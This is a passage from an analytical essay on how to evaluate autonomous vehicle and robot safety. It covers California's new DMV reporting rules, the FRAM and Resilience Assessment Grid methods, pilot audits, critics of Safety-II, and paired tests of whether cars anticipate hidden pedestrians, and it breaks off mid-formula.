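Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, has proposed definitions that would give such a list a firmer basis. Industry standards commonly define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability and severity of physical harm to people. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which Koopman wrote with the law professor William Widen, broadens this definition in three ways. A loss can be any adverse outcome, including damage to property or the environment and harm to society. Risk includes patterns of losses, so many small losses can matter together. A system is safe only if it meets all its safety constraints, some of which may limit things other than average risk, so a company could not use a low crash rate to make up for a broken constraint.

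These definitions easily cover the incursion on US 101 if there is a constraint against entering closed work zones. They also cover the blocked fire crews, since obstruction harms society and repeated obstruction is a pattern. The car on Interstate 280 would probably have broken a constraint too, by trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

Constraints help less when someone steps in early. If a motorcycle officer blocks a car before it moves, the car breaks no constraint, even if it would have driven into the motorcade. A car that has never met a traffic break hasn't broken a constraint about traffic breaks either. Koopman and Widen also expect engineers to look for hazards beforehand and to learn from experience on the road, so they don't propose judging safety from a list of violations alone. Both tasks need evidence that the list doesn't provide.

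A failure count can include safety margins if someone sets a threshold. A regulator could require cars to stay at least two metres from any road worker and count each breach. Passing a worker at 1.9 metres would then be a failure, while passing at 2.1 metres or at 20 metres would be a success. Evaluators can turn almost any process measure into a failure count this way, but the count records only whether each episode breached the threshold. They also have to think of measuring that distance in the first place.

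### What California now requires

California has put a longer list into practice. On 28 April 2026 the DMV announced rules that, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), focus data reporting on new measures such as system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. The part that governs commercial service is California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. It requires these reports:

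| Report | What a company must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | The full report it sends to NHTSA | On NHTSA's deadlines |
| Safety defects | A copy of the defect report it files with NHTSA | The same day |
| Immobilisations | Driverless cars that became stuck and needed a person to intervene | Quarterly |
| System failures | Cases in which the person in the driver's seat took over because the system had failed | Quarterly, for cars that rely on such a person |
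| Mileage | Miles that each car drove itself on public roads | Quarterly |
| Police notices | Traffic violations that an officer alleges, from July 2026 | Within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer flags a danger |
| Hard braking | Braking events in the previous 12 months | With the first application for a deployment permit |

The DMV can also demand information about almost any other incident, including one it learned of from a credible report on a public platform, and can make the company identify every incident of the same type. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can immediately restrict a fleet's size, hours or roads. It lifts the restriction once the company submits data that convince the DMV the problem is fixed.

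Companies running driverless cars must now certify that emergency officials can reach, within 30 seconds, someone who knows the car's situation. They must also direct their fleets out of an area within two minutes of an emergency message. SFMTA had asked for regular data on how often companies meet the 30-second standard, but Article 3.8 doesn't require it. The state's Public Utilities Commission also has its own requirements for robotaxi companies, which the new rules leave unchanged, according to Inside Global Tech.

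These rules go well beyond collisions and give the DMV several ways to learn of events like those of November, but most of them depend on somebody noticing. A car that drives through a line of cones and carries on has not crashed or become stuck, so it appears in neither the crash reports nor the quarterly ones. The DMV will hear of it if an officer writes a notice, a witness posts a video or the company decides that the car has a safety defect. A car that stops at the cones and can't continue without help does go into the next quarterly report. The routine reports can therefore miss the more dangerous mistake even though they record the more cautious one.

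Overcautious mistakes, such as stopping in traffic, may also go unrecorded. In a letter, SFMTA warned that the DMV's December draft defined an immobilisation as happening in an "active travel lane", which would let companies decide what counts as active. It also feared that a car waiting 10, 20 or 30 minutes for a remote assistant might not count as stuck. The DMV revised its proposals again after that letter, so these criticisms may not all apply to the final text.

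California no longer requires companies testing cars with a driver on board to report every disengagement, meaning every time the car leaves autonomous mode. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department dropped these reports because they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Test drivers often take over as a precaution, so the number of disengagements partly reflects how cautious the drivers are. Companies now report only cases in which the driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably.

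That is a reasonable way to cut out noise, but it may also cut out some rescues. Suppose every sensor and computer is working, but the car still heads for a closed lane until the test driver steers away. Whether the company has to report this depends on whether a bad decision by working software counts as a malfunction.

If the DMV publishes the mileage reports, outsiders should be able to calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo. SFMTA had also asked for mileage by county and large city, but Article 3.8 requires only a total for each car. Even a breakdown by type of road would not be enough to judge the incursions, because that requires knowing how many closures the cars met, which none of the required reports includes. Twelve incursions would be a failure rate of 80% if the cars met 15 closures, but 0.08% if they met 15,000.

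### The trips on which nothing happened

The DMV already knows which process measures it would want, but it can demand them in detail only after a crash or a police notice. It can then require plots of the distance and speed difference between the car and whatever was in its path, the car's speed, its braking and steering commands, and camera footage that shows what it was tracking. These data would show how much margin the car had left. Waymo carries passengers on more than half a million trips a week, and nearly all of them end without a crash or a police notice.

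Suppose two fleets each pass 1,000 freeway closures without a car entering the closed section. Cars in one fleet leave the closed lane 300 metres before the first cone, and cars in the other leave it 30 metres before. Neither fleet has a failure on record, however many kinds of event count as failures. But the second fleet has much less room for error on a night when rain hides the cones until the last moment.

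The list also doesn't show why each pass ended well. The car may have recognised the closure, followed the vehicle ahead around it, been waved across by a worker, or had a route that never used the closed lane. Only the first of these is much evidence that the car will handle the next closure alone. To tell them apart, evaluators need a record of what the car detected, when it began to respond, and what the people around it were doing.

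Among California's reports, those on hard braking come closest to a process measure, but counting events is not enough. SFMTA supported the reports as a leading indicator of crash risk, but added that sudden braking can be an excellent response to something nobody could have foreseen or the last-second result of failing to drive defensively. A total doesn't distinguish between the two. A low total is also ambiguous, because the fleet may be keeping its distance or failing to brake when it should. The December draft also covered only roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or more, and SFMTA objected that San Francisco has virtually none.

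Regulators have a practical reason not to ask for more data. SFMTA accepts that the DMV has to limit braking reports, because otherwise the DMV would receive more data than it could analyse, and full records of every trip would contain far more. A regulator could instead ask for records of a random sample of trips, or of every pass through a construction zone. It would still have to work out which measurements indicate danger. For example, the distance a car keeps from the cones is useful evidence only if cars that keep a greater distance hit fewer people.

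Before Waymo's cars can return, the DMV wants evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones. A few more months without a reported incursion would be weak evidence if the cars met few closures in that time. A stronger case would include data on the closures they passed without trouble, such as how far ahead they detected the cones and how much room they left the workers.

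## How ordinary performance is studied

Records of the construction zones that Waymo's cars drove through safely would help the DMV only if someone knew how to analyse uneventful driving. Resilience engineers have two well-known methods for studying work that goes well: a way of modelling how tasks affect each other, and a questionnaire. They devised both for organisations, and a few researchers have since tried them on automated vehicles.

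### Functional resonance

Hollnagel introduced the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) in 2004. An analyst using it describes how people and machines normally do a job, then looks for ordinary variations that could combine to cause an accident. The term "resonance" comes from physics, where small pushes at the right moments can make a swing go very high.

Grabbe, Gales and colleagues (2021), in *Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic*, divide the method into four steps:

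1. List the functions, meaning the things that have to happen for the job to succeed, and describe each by six aspects.
2. State how each function's output varies. It may come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it may be precise, acceptable or imprecise.
3. Trace how variation in one function affects the functions that depend on it. A later function can amplify the variation, damp it or pass it on unchanged.
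4. Decide how to monitor the variations that lead to trouble and how to damp them, without trying to remove variation altogether.

The six aspects are input (what starts the function or what it works on), output (what it produces), precondition (what must happen first), resource (what it needs or uses up), control (what supervises or regulates it) and time (when it has to start or finish). Functions connect when the output of one becomes one of the other five aspects of another. In a software development example from Macedo and Pierce (2022), in *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop*, source code is the output of coding and the input of code review. A quality team reads the review reports and sends back advice, which acts as a control on later reviews.

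Now suppose a hospital robot takes medicines from the pharmacy to a ward two floors up. It should leave the lift at 11:50, and catering staff bring out the lunch trolleys at noon. An analyst might describe its last function, driving along the ward corridor, like this:

| Aspect | Driving along the ward corridor | Depends on or supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The robot is outside the lift | Riding the lift |
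| Output | The medicines reach the nurses' station | The ward's medicine round |
| Precondition | The robot knows its position on the map | Scanning the corridor |
| Resource | Battery charge and a clear view of the doorways | Charging, parking the trolleys |
| Control | A speed limit of 1.2 metres per second | The hospital's robot settings |
| Time | Delivery is due by noon | The ward's timetable |

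Three outputs vary on ordinary days. The lift is sometimes ten minutes late because visitors are using it. When the robot is late, its software raises its speed from 0.8 to 1.2 metres per second, which is still within the limit. Catering staff sometimes park a trolley beside a doorway, which the hospital allows. The trolley reduces the distance at which the robot can see a person stepping out of the doorway from two metres to 0.7 metres.

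If this robot has the same reaction time and braking as the two delivery robots at the blind corner, its stopping distance depends only on its speed:

| Lift | Trolley by the doorway | Stopping distance | Distance at which the robot sees the person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | No | 0.45 m | 2 m | Stops |
| Late | No | 0.84 m | 2 m | Stops |
| On time | Yes | 0.45 m | 0.7 m | Stops |
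| Late | Yes | 0.84 m | 0.7 m | Hits the person at about 0.65 m/s |

Nothing has broken in the last row, and nobody has ignored a rule. The danger comes from two variations that are harmless separately.

These conditions are also more likely to occur together than they seem. Suppose the lift is late on one run in ten, and trolleys stand in the corridor for a tenth of the day. If the two were independent, the dangerous combination would occur on one run in 100. But a late lift delays the robot until the trolleys are out, so the figure could be as high as one run in ten.

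The hospital could remove the danger without making the lift run on time. It could stop the robot from making up lost time, or limit it to one metre per second wherever something hides a doorway, which would reduce its stopping distance to 0.63 metres.

An ordinary hazard analysis would probably also have found that the robot could be moving too fast to stop for somebody behind an obstacle. FRAM adds the connection with the lift, which an engineer examining only the robot could easily miss. FRAM does not supply the probabilities or the braking formula, so the analyst needs other methods to work out how likely the accident is.

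### FRAM studies of driving

In *Safety of automated driving*, Grabbe, Kellnberger and colleagues (2020) first applied FRAM to overtaking on a rural road. They argued that existing approval methods could not prove automated vehicles safe, and that developers should use FRAM while designing the vehicles.

Grabbe and colleagues modelled the same manoeuvre in much more detail in 2021. In their scenario, a car is stuck behind another travelling at 80 kilometres per hour on a straight road with a limit of 100, and a line of cars is approaching in the other lane. The researchers started from a published breakdown of the driving task, then corrected it by observing and interviewing ten drivers in a simulator. Seven human factors specialists checked the result. The final model has 285 functions, covering the overtaking car, the car in front, the car behind and the oncoming traffic.

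The model is the same whether a person or a computer drives the overtaking car, except for the variability of each function. The researchers estimated this variability from interviews and a simulator study with 30 people for human drivers, and from interviews with automation experts for the automated car.

They then calculated how much variability each function receives and passes on. Five functions were highly variable with a human driver, compared with 25 with automation. With a human driver, the riskiest functions mostly involved action, such as keeping a safe distance from the car in front, while with automation they mostly involved perceiving and judging the situation. The researchers concluded that developers should aim for cooperation between driver and automation rather than full automation.

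A fault analysis typically examines what happens when a part breaks or a person makes a mistake. In this model, some functions also help to keep the manoeuvre safe by staying steady. The normal driving of the car in front and the oncoming car varied little but strongly affected everything else. An engineer looking for faults has little reason to list a car that is driving normally, yet an automated car that relies on it could be in trouble when that car behaves differently. But the study compares people with automation rather than FRAM with fault analysis, so it doesn't show how much a fault analysis of the same manoeuvre would have missed.

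The recommendation against full automation has weak support. The figure of 25 highly variable functions comes from expert ratings made in about 2021, not from measurements of an automated car. Waymo's cars have since had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets. The two findings don't contradict each other, because those streets involve little overtaking into oncoming traffic, but the crash data are much better evidence about harm than the ratings are.

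Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022) tested part of the model experimentally in *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, with 40 people driving the overtaking scenario in a simulator. In some runs the car in front weaved, braked and accelerated abruptly, and in others the oncoming cars approached at 120 kilometres per hour instead of 100. The researchers used the model to predict which parts of the driver's performance each change would affect, and set 70% as the lowest acceptable accuracy.

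In the basic version without time pressure, the predictions were right for 22 of 28 functions (79%) when the car in front behaved erratically, and for 8 of 15 (53%) when the oncoming traffic was faster. With a truck in front instead of a car, the figure for faster oncoming traffic fell to 27%. Grabbe and colleagues describe the model's predictive validity as limited.

Even the 79% is less impressive than it looks. Someone who knew nothing about driving could have beaten the 285-function model in both tests by guessing that every function would change. That guess would have scored 96% in this test, where 27 of the 28 functions changed by the researchers' criterion, and 60% in the other.

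The criterion may be part of the problem, because the researchers defined everyday variation by a 95% confidence interval. If this is the usual interval around a mean, then with 20 drivers in each group it extends only about half a standard deviation either side of the mean. Individual drives vary much more than that, so a driver who repeated the unchanged scenario could easily appear to have responded to a change. The study needed repeated runs of the same scenario to show how much people vary when nothing has changed.

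Grabbe (2023) later told a meeting of FRAM users that such a model is only partly falsifiable, because interactions between functions are hard to test and the model has no single output to check. He thinks researchers can calibrate a FRAM model but not really validate it. This seriously limits its use as evidence that a vehicle is safe, but matters less to a designer who wants ideas about what to test.

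In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) used FRAM to model a whole transport service, in this case automated package delivery. They combined it with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's method for finding hazards, and found the combination suitable for studying hazards that arise from relationships between components.

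Bloomfield and colleagues argue for looking beyond the vehicle because a car with a critical fault can protect itself by stopping at the roadside, but the service must still recover the car, find another way to complete the journey and tell everyone affected where the car is. They note that international car safety standards dealt only with the vehicle. A vehicle-level analysis can miss cases like the driverless cars that blocked San Francisco's fire crews, since each car may have been stationary and in working order.

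### The Resilience Assessment Grid

The Resilience Assessment Grid (RAG) is Hollnagel's questionnaire for rating an organisation's four abilities. For a hospital's robot fleet, an assessor might ask how quickly a technician can reach a stuck robot, who reviews near misses, and whether anyone checks the ward timetable before changing delivery times. The hospital could repeat the questionnaire a year later to see which abilities had improved.

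Such ratings can help managers notice a neglected ability, but they are based on opinion. A team that has never had to rescue a robot during a fire alarm may honestly rate its ability to respond as excellent. The questions also vary between organisations, so a hospital's scores are not comparable with a warehouse's.

Fanas Rojas, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Evaluation of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Resilience Engineering*, applied the grid to an autonomous vehicle to measure safety without relying on crashes per mile. They tested a Pure Pursuit controller, a simple program that steers a car towards a point further along its planned path. They ran the car at different speeds in Carla, a driving simulator, and used the grid to evaluate its ability to respond. The car showed lower overall resilience at higher speeds.

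The scores therefore reflect how well one steering program followed a path in simulation. They do not cover monitoring, learning or anticipation, all of which Hollnagel considers essential. Unsurprisingly, a simple steering program copes worse with disturbances at higher speeds. An engineer could show this by measuring how far the car strayed from its path, and that distance would be easier to compare between vehicles than a resilience score.

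Fanas Rojas and colleagues concluded that the grid can evaluate the safety of automated vehicles in advance, and planned to apply it to commercial systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving. That conclusion holds only if cars with higher scores cause less harm, which an experiment with one controller cannot show.

### Pilots on ordinary flights

The best evidence that ordinary work contains useful information about safety comes from studies of people, especially airline pilots. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit during a scheduled flight. The observer records the threats the crew faces, such as bad weather or a late runway change, as well as the crew's errors and how the crew handles both. Airlines keep the records confidential so that pilots will fly as they normally do.

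*Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) summarised about 4,500 of these flights. Crews met roughly four threats per flight and managed about nine in ten of them successfully. They made at least one error on about 80% of flights.

Almost none of those errors led to an accident, so a count of errors alone would be a poor guide to how dangerous an airline is. The audits also record how often crews encountered each kind of problem, so an airline can calculate the share of runway changes that its crews handled badly. California's reports do not contain enough information to calculate the same share for freeway closures.

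In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook and colleagues at NASA (2019) compared how often pilots manage malfunctions with how often human error contributes to accidents. Airliners made about 244 million flights between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error contributed to 80% of these, it played a part in about 310. Pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights, or nearly 49 million times over the same period. That is about 157,000 malfunctions managed for every accident involving human error.

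The ratio shows how much of what pilots do is missing from accident statistics. It does not show that pilots prevented 157,000 accidents for each one they helped to cause, because many malfunctions are minor and would have hurt nobody. To estimate how many accidents pilots prevented, researchers would need to know what would have happened if the crew had not responded. For a robot, they can sometimes find out by replaying a run in simulation with one response removed.

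Robots already record much of what a cockpit observer would write down. But an observer can also ask a pilot why she slowed down early, whereas an analyst with a robot's log has to infer the reason from the robot's behaviour.

### Objections from other safety researchers

In *Safety-III*, Leveson rejects the contrast between Safety-I and Safety-II, partly because the mainly reactive approach called Safety-I has never been the prevailing practice in any industry. Hospitals sterilise instruments to prevent infections, and aircraft designers choose connectors that mechanics cannot join incorrectly. Engineers also investigate accidents, but they put most of their effort into finding hazards beforehand and designing them out.

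The same is true of some robot testing. Liu and colleagues, for example, searched for crashes in simulation and found faults in Autoware before those faults could hurt anybody. Failure-centred evaluation can therefore identify dangers before they cause harm, as long as testers think of the right failures or have a program that finds them.

Leveson also objects that "going right" has no clear meaning. A chemical plant can meet its daily production target while releasing more toxic waste. Standard safety engineering avoids this ambiguity by naming the losses that matter and the hazards that could lead to them.

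This objection to counting successes is sound, but it applies less to process measures. For example, "the robot could have stopped at every doorway" is a specific claim about a named hazard, and testers can check it even on runs where nobody stepped out.

Leveson warns that success makes people overconfident. Hospital staff used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw and a gradual change in how operators worked led to a massive overdose. In another hospital, a nurse had never given a certain medication before one type of surgery, and no patient had suffered. Then the hospital introduced a new procedure that required the medication, but nobody told the nurse or settled who was responsible for it. Patients went without the medication, and investigators traced the causes only after the third such case.

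The nurse's earlier record would have looked like successful everyday work, and imitating it would have been dangerous under the new procedure. But the investigators explained the omission by studying how staff normally handed over patients and shared information. This was useful because it began with a known hazard.

Leveson sees little reason to ask why things usually go right, because "we trained people or designed devices to do those things." This reasoning works for a conventional brake, whose designers can explain why it stops the car, but it is much weaker for a learned policy. Developers choose the training data and the goal, but nobody writes the rule that makes the robot slow at a particular doorway. They may not know whether it is responding to the doorway, the floor colour or a person it can see through the glass, so they have reason to investigate why a run went well.

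Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues (2022), in *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, are more sympathetic to Safety-II but find it hard to use. They point out that FRAM offers little guidance on turning a description of variability into an improvement. Its advice to "dampen" variability can lead back to rules and restrictions, which are Safety-I methods. Researchers have used FRAM in many settings but often struggle to show that the work improved afterwards. It is also unclear what would count as improvement, since judging Safety-II by the number of accidents seems to contradict its purpose.

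Cooper (2020), a specialist in workplace safety, is much harsher. In *The Emperor has no clothes*, he calls Safety-II and related approaches a collection of untested propositions and reports finding no peer-reviewed evidence that they reduce injuries. He adds that their advocates have never said which measures should replace incident counts. Since 1994, Australia's construction industry has used "positive performance indicators", which track what companies do to manage safety. According to the research Cooper cites, reliable links between these indicators and safety outcomes are rare.

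Cooper also describes deep-sea fishing, where skippers decide for themselves how far to push into bad weather. In a study he cites, formal safety structures halved the rate of fatal incidents. Cooper goes too far in treating this as a direct comparison between resilience engineering and Safety-I, because a skipper who keeps fishing in a storm may be failing to anticipate trouble, which is one of the abilities Hollnagel wants to strengthen. The example does show that giving experienced people more freedom isn't enough to keep them safe.

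The best replies start by combining the two views, as Hollnagel and colleagues did. Verhagen and colleagues suggest standard procedures for repetitive, predictable work and more flexibility where conditions change constantly. They also propose using accident investigations to choose which everyday work to study. This addresses the concern that there is too much normal work to examine and keeps the study focused on a known source of harm.

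One example is a secretary who kept a personal checklist for patients taking blood thinners before surgery. The secretary had no formal responsibility for this, but used the list to spot unusual treatment plans and then phoned the doctors to check them. An accident database would not show this safeguard, and a hospital could remove it by reorganising an office. A robot may depend on people in the same way, for example if porters routinely move trolleys out of its path.

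Verhagen and colleagues also reinterpret some successful safety programmes in Safety-II terms. Research on "failure to rescue", meaning death after a major surgical complication, has led hospitals to set up systems for noticing deterioration early and sending emergency teams. These programmes strengthen monitoring and response, and deaths after complications are a natural way to judge them because they show how well the hospital saves patients who are already in trouble. This measure still counts failures, so it supports combining the two approaches more than it supports Safety-II by itself.

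Cooper's demand for evidence has largely not been met. The simulator test of the overtaking model was a serious attempt to check a FRAM model's predictions, but the results were poor. Cooper's own preferred measure, the share of observed work that people do safely, has a similar weakness. He accepts that injuries can still happen when that share is high, as they can with any measure other than injuries themselves.

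### Adjustment or noise

Leveson agrees that people usually vary their work for good reasons, but points out that nobody wants car brakes to vary. A robot may slow down because a trolley hides a doorway, or because its policy chooses between possible movements partly at random. Small differences in sensor readings can also change what it does.

To tell these apart, a tester can change something that ought to affect the robot's behaviour, then change something that ought not to. For the hospital robot, the test could work like this:

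1. Run the robot past an empty doorway 50 times, from the same starting point, and record its speed each time. This shows how much it varies when nothing has changed.
2. Park a trolley so that it hides the doorway, and run the robot another 50 times.
3. Move the trolley to a blank stretch of wall at the same distance from the robot's path, where it hides nothing, and repeat the runs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot averages 1.2 metres per second past the empty doorway, 0.9 when the trolley hides the doorway and 1.19 when the trolley is against the blank wall. If its speed has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each condition, the margin of error on a difference between two averages is 1.96 × 0.1 × √(2/50), or about 0.04. The drop of 0.3 when the trolley hides the doorway is well outside that margin, so it is a real response, but the drop of 0.01 with the trolley against the wall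 could easily be chance.

Other results would need different explanations:

| Trolley hides the doorway | Trolley is against a blank wall | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot slows | No change | It responds to the hidden doorway |
| Robot slows | Robot slows as much | It responds to trolleys, or to anything unusual |
| No change | No change | Its variation is noise, or a response to something else |
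| No change | Robot slows | It has learned a misleading cue |

One pair of conditions isn't enough, because the robot might be reacting to a familiar arrangement of trolley and doorway rather than to the blocked view. In HazardArena, robots trained to refuse dangerous tasks learned to react to surface features of a scene. The tester should therefore replace the trolley with a bed, a folding screen and an open cupboard door in turn. Moving each object a little at a time would also show whether the robot slows more as its view gets shorter.

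This is easier with robots than with people. Drivers in a simulator remember the previous run and may start to expect the same event, but a robot running a fixed policy carries nothing over if its memory is reset between runs. In simulation, a tester can also replay the same random numbers with and without the trolley, which cancels much of the noise.

A purposeful adjustment can still be too small. With the trolley in place, the robot has to pass the doorway at less than about 1.07 metres per second to stop within 0.7 metres. A robot that reliably slowed from 1.2 to 1.1 metres per second would pass the test for purpose but still hit the person.

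Noise also matters, even when the average speed is safe. The robot in the example averages 0.9 metres per second beside the hidden doorway, but if its speeds follow a normal distribution, on about one run in 20 it will be going too fast to stop in time. If people rarely step out, the robot could complete hundreds of hospital deliveries without a collision despite repeatedly passing the doorway too fast. The problem would be visible in the speed log after a few dozen runs.

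## Measuring anticipation

A hospital robot that slows because a trolley hides a doorway is anticipating a possible hazard. Testers can check for anticipation without knowing how the robot's policy works. They look at whether its behaviour changes with the chance of a hazard before the hazard comes into view, because anything it does afterwards is a reaction.

The change also has to reduce the danger. A car that sped up to get past a row of parked vehicles before anyone stepped out would be responding to the vehicles, but if someone did step out, it would hit them harder.

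### The child behind the van

A car approaches a parked van, and a child may step out from behind it into the car's path, 15 metres ahead. The car takes 0.5 seconds to start braking and then slows at 7 metres per second squared. The stopping-distance formula from the blind corner gives these results for two speeds:

| Speed when the child appears | Distance before braking | Braking distance needed | Total | Result |
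|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 5.0 m | 7.1 m | 12.1 m | Stops 2.9 m short |
| 13 m/s (47 km/h) | 6.5 m | 12.1 m | 18.6 m | Hits the child at about 7 m/s |

The faster car has 8.5 metres left when it starts to brake, so it hits the child at √(13² − 2 × 7 × 8.5), or about 7 metres per second. It could have stopped in time from at most about 11.4 metres per second. If no child appears, both cars drive past the van and have the same record.

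Traffic engineers have two standard measures of close calls, and neither separates these cars. Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their present speed and direction. For a car closing on something directly ahead,

TTC = d / (v₁ − v₂),

where d is the gap, v₁ the car's speed and v₂ the speed of whatever is in front. If the child steps out and stops in the road, TTC is 1.5 seconds for the slower car and 1.15 for the faster one.

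Post-encroachment time (PET) applies when two paths cross:

PET = t₂ − t₁,

where t₁ is the moment the first road user leaves the crossing point and t₂ the moment the second one arrives. If the child runs clear at 4.0 seconds and the car gets there at 5.2, PET is 1.2 seconds. TTC goes back to a 1972 paper by John Hayward and PET to a 1978 paper by Brian Allen and colleagues. Researchers still cite both, for example in *AgenticConflictLens* (2026), which is about finding evidence of traffic conflicts in long videos.

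Both formulas need a second road user. While the child stays hidden, the car has no gap or closing speed to measure, and the van does not help because it stands beside the car's path. If nobody crosses, t₁ does not exist. (Whether close calls predict crashes at all is a separate matter.)

An evaluator can avoid this problem by placing an imaginary child at the edge of the van and calculating how much room the car would have had to stop. The slower car has 2.9 metres to spare and the faster one is 3.6 metres short. This method works on any recorded drive and puts nobody in danger. But the evaluator has to decide where the imaginary child could be, and if it can be behind anything, at any distance, every car on a narrow street will fail.

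### Adding and removing a cue

A good margin on one drive doesn't show why the car was going slowly, since it may drive slowly on every street. A tester can find out by adding or removing one cue and comparing the runs, as with the hospital robot's trolley. If the cue is a parked van, the tester can compare the car's speed or its distance from the van. A ball rolling out between parked cars suggests that a child may follow, so the car should slow down or move over, but a ball lying still in a garden should make little difference. A robot carrying hot soup should slow down at a wet patch of floor but not at a dark tile of the same shape. In a kitchen, the tester may instead check the order of actions, such as whether a robot moves a nearby towel away before lighting a burner.

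Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran a large paired test of this kind on driving models. They rebuilt real streets in simulation, then inserted a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who comes out from behind it between 1.1 and 2 seconds before the car would arrive. Each scene has a twin with the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian. The final test had 200 pairs. The researchers scored three models before and after five rounds of extra training on similar scenes, with 1 as the maximum:

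| Model | Avoids collision | Slows before the pedestrian is visible | Brakes more afterwards | Brakes needlessly in the twin | Progress in the twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, before | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| AutoVLA, after | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| ReCogDrive, before | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| ReCogDrive, after | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
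| LAW, before | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| LAW, after | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.87 |

AutoVLA and ReCogDrive avoided more collisions after training mainly because they slowed down earlier. They still braked poorly once the pedestrian was in view. The collision column alone does not show this weakness, which matters because a pedestrian can also step out where no parked vehicle gives a warning.

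The untrained LAW model has a perfect score for slowing in advance, and it got this score by hardly moving. The design allows this because the parked vehicle is present in both twins. Comparing them shows whether a model responds to the pedestrian, but it cannot show that the parked vehicle made the model slow down. That would take another scene, with an open road:

| Scene | What a good driver does | What the scene exposes |
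|---|---|---|
| Open road | Keeps its speed | A car that is slow everywhere |
| Parked van, no child | Slows a little and carries on | A car that ignores the van, or stalls beside it |
| Parked van, child steps out | Slows a little, then stops | A car that reacts late or brakes too gently |

The scores in the table of models also describe plans, because Luo and colleagues showed each model fixed moments from a scene and checked the path it proposed. A model can learn to anticipate in its plans without learning to do so when it drives. When AutoVLA drove the simulated car itself, the training that had improved its plans raised its rate of hitting pedestrians from 36% to 75%. Two rounds of training aimed at continuous driving then cut the rate to 12%.

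The researchers also tested ReCogDrive in a full-size car on a closed track, using a dummy as the pedestrian. The original model passed the dummy safely in one of five trials, and the version trained on plans did so in four of five. With so few trials, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in five, so the speeds are more informative. When the dummy appeared, the trained version was typically moving at 2.9 metres per second and the original at 4.0. The lower speed gave the trained version 3.6 seconds before the conflict point, compared with 1.9 for the original. The version that had done best in simulated driving approached at 4.4 metres per second and passed safely only twice.

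A car that hits someone who was hidden may have failed to anticipate them, or it may have had time to stop once they appeared and not used it. *OnCue* (Ma, Song et al., 2026) separates these cases. It adds hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles to recorded traffic, then searches up to 1,316 braking and steering manoeuvres, starting when the hazard becomes visible. If at least one manoeuvre is safe, the case is "Reactive". If none is safe, but one would have been if the car could have seen through the obstruction, the case is "Anticipatory".

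An older method attributes a collision to an obstruction if making the obstruction transparent prevents the collision. Ma and colleagues applied this rule to 515 of their cases with the planner PDM-Closed, and it identified 56 such collisions. In 35 of those, the search found a safe manoeuvre that began after the hazard came into view, so the planner could have avoided the crash by reacting better.

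The labels depend on the approaching car's speed. When Ma and colleagues made their reference car 20% slower, about half of the Anticipatory cases with pedestrians and cyclists became Reactive. We would expect this from the van example, where the car can avoid the child at 10 metres per second but not at 13.

### Comparisons with human drivers

Paired tests can show that a car slows for a van, but a regulator also needs to know whether it slows enough. One standard is what a good human driver would do. Waymo has published the most detailed attempts to apply this standard.

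*Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano et al., 2021) describes simulations of 72 fatal crashes that happened around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, with Waymo's software replacing one of the vehicles in each simulation. In 52 simulations the software replaced the initiator, the road user whose surprising action began the conflict, and in 39 it replaced the responder, who had to deal with that action. It prevented every crash as initiator, without any urgent manoeuvre, and an estimated 82% as responder. According to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the software avoided or reduced the severity of every crash except those in which another vehicle struck it from behind.

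Of the two results, the initiator result comes closer to measuring anticipation, because the software never got into the dangerous situation. But the comparison is an easy one. Every human initiator in the set had started a fatal crash, and a car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will avoid starting many such crashes without anticipating anything. The set also contains only crashes that people had, so it cannot reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause. Waymo's crash rates in service are now much better evidence about harm than these simulations.

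For the responder role, the researchers needed a stricter standard than the performance of whoever was driving. They modelled a driver who is always sober and always watching the conflict, which no real person manages all the time, and called the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict".

The difficult part was the model's reaction time. A laboratory test can time a reaction from the moment a light comes on, but a car edging out of a side street becomes a threat gradually, so it isn't clear when to start timing. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) summarises the solution that Johan Engström and colleagues proposed in 2022. Timing starts with the first evidence against the driver's expectations about what other people will do, for instance that the car in the side street will wait. As evidence accumulates, the driver's belief shifts, and the driver responds once there is enough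 evidence.

In the version that Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe, this becomes a straight line fitted to data on human drivers:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time,

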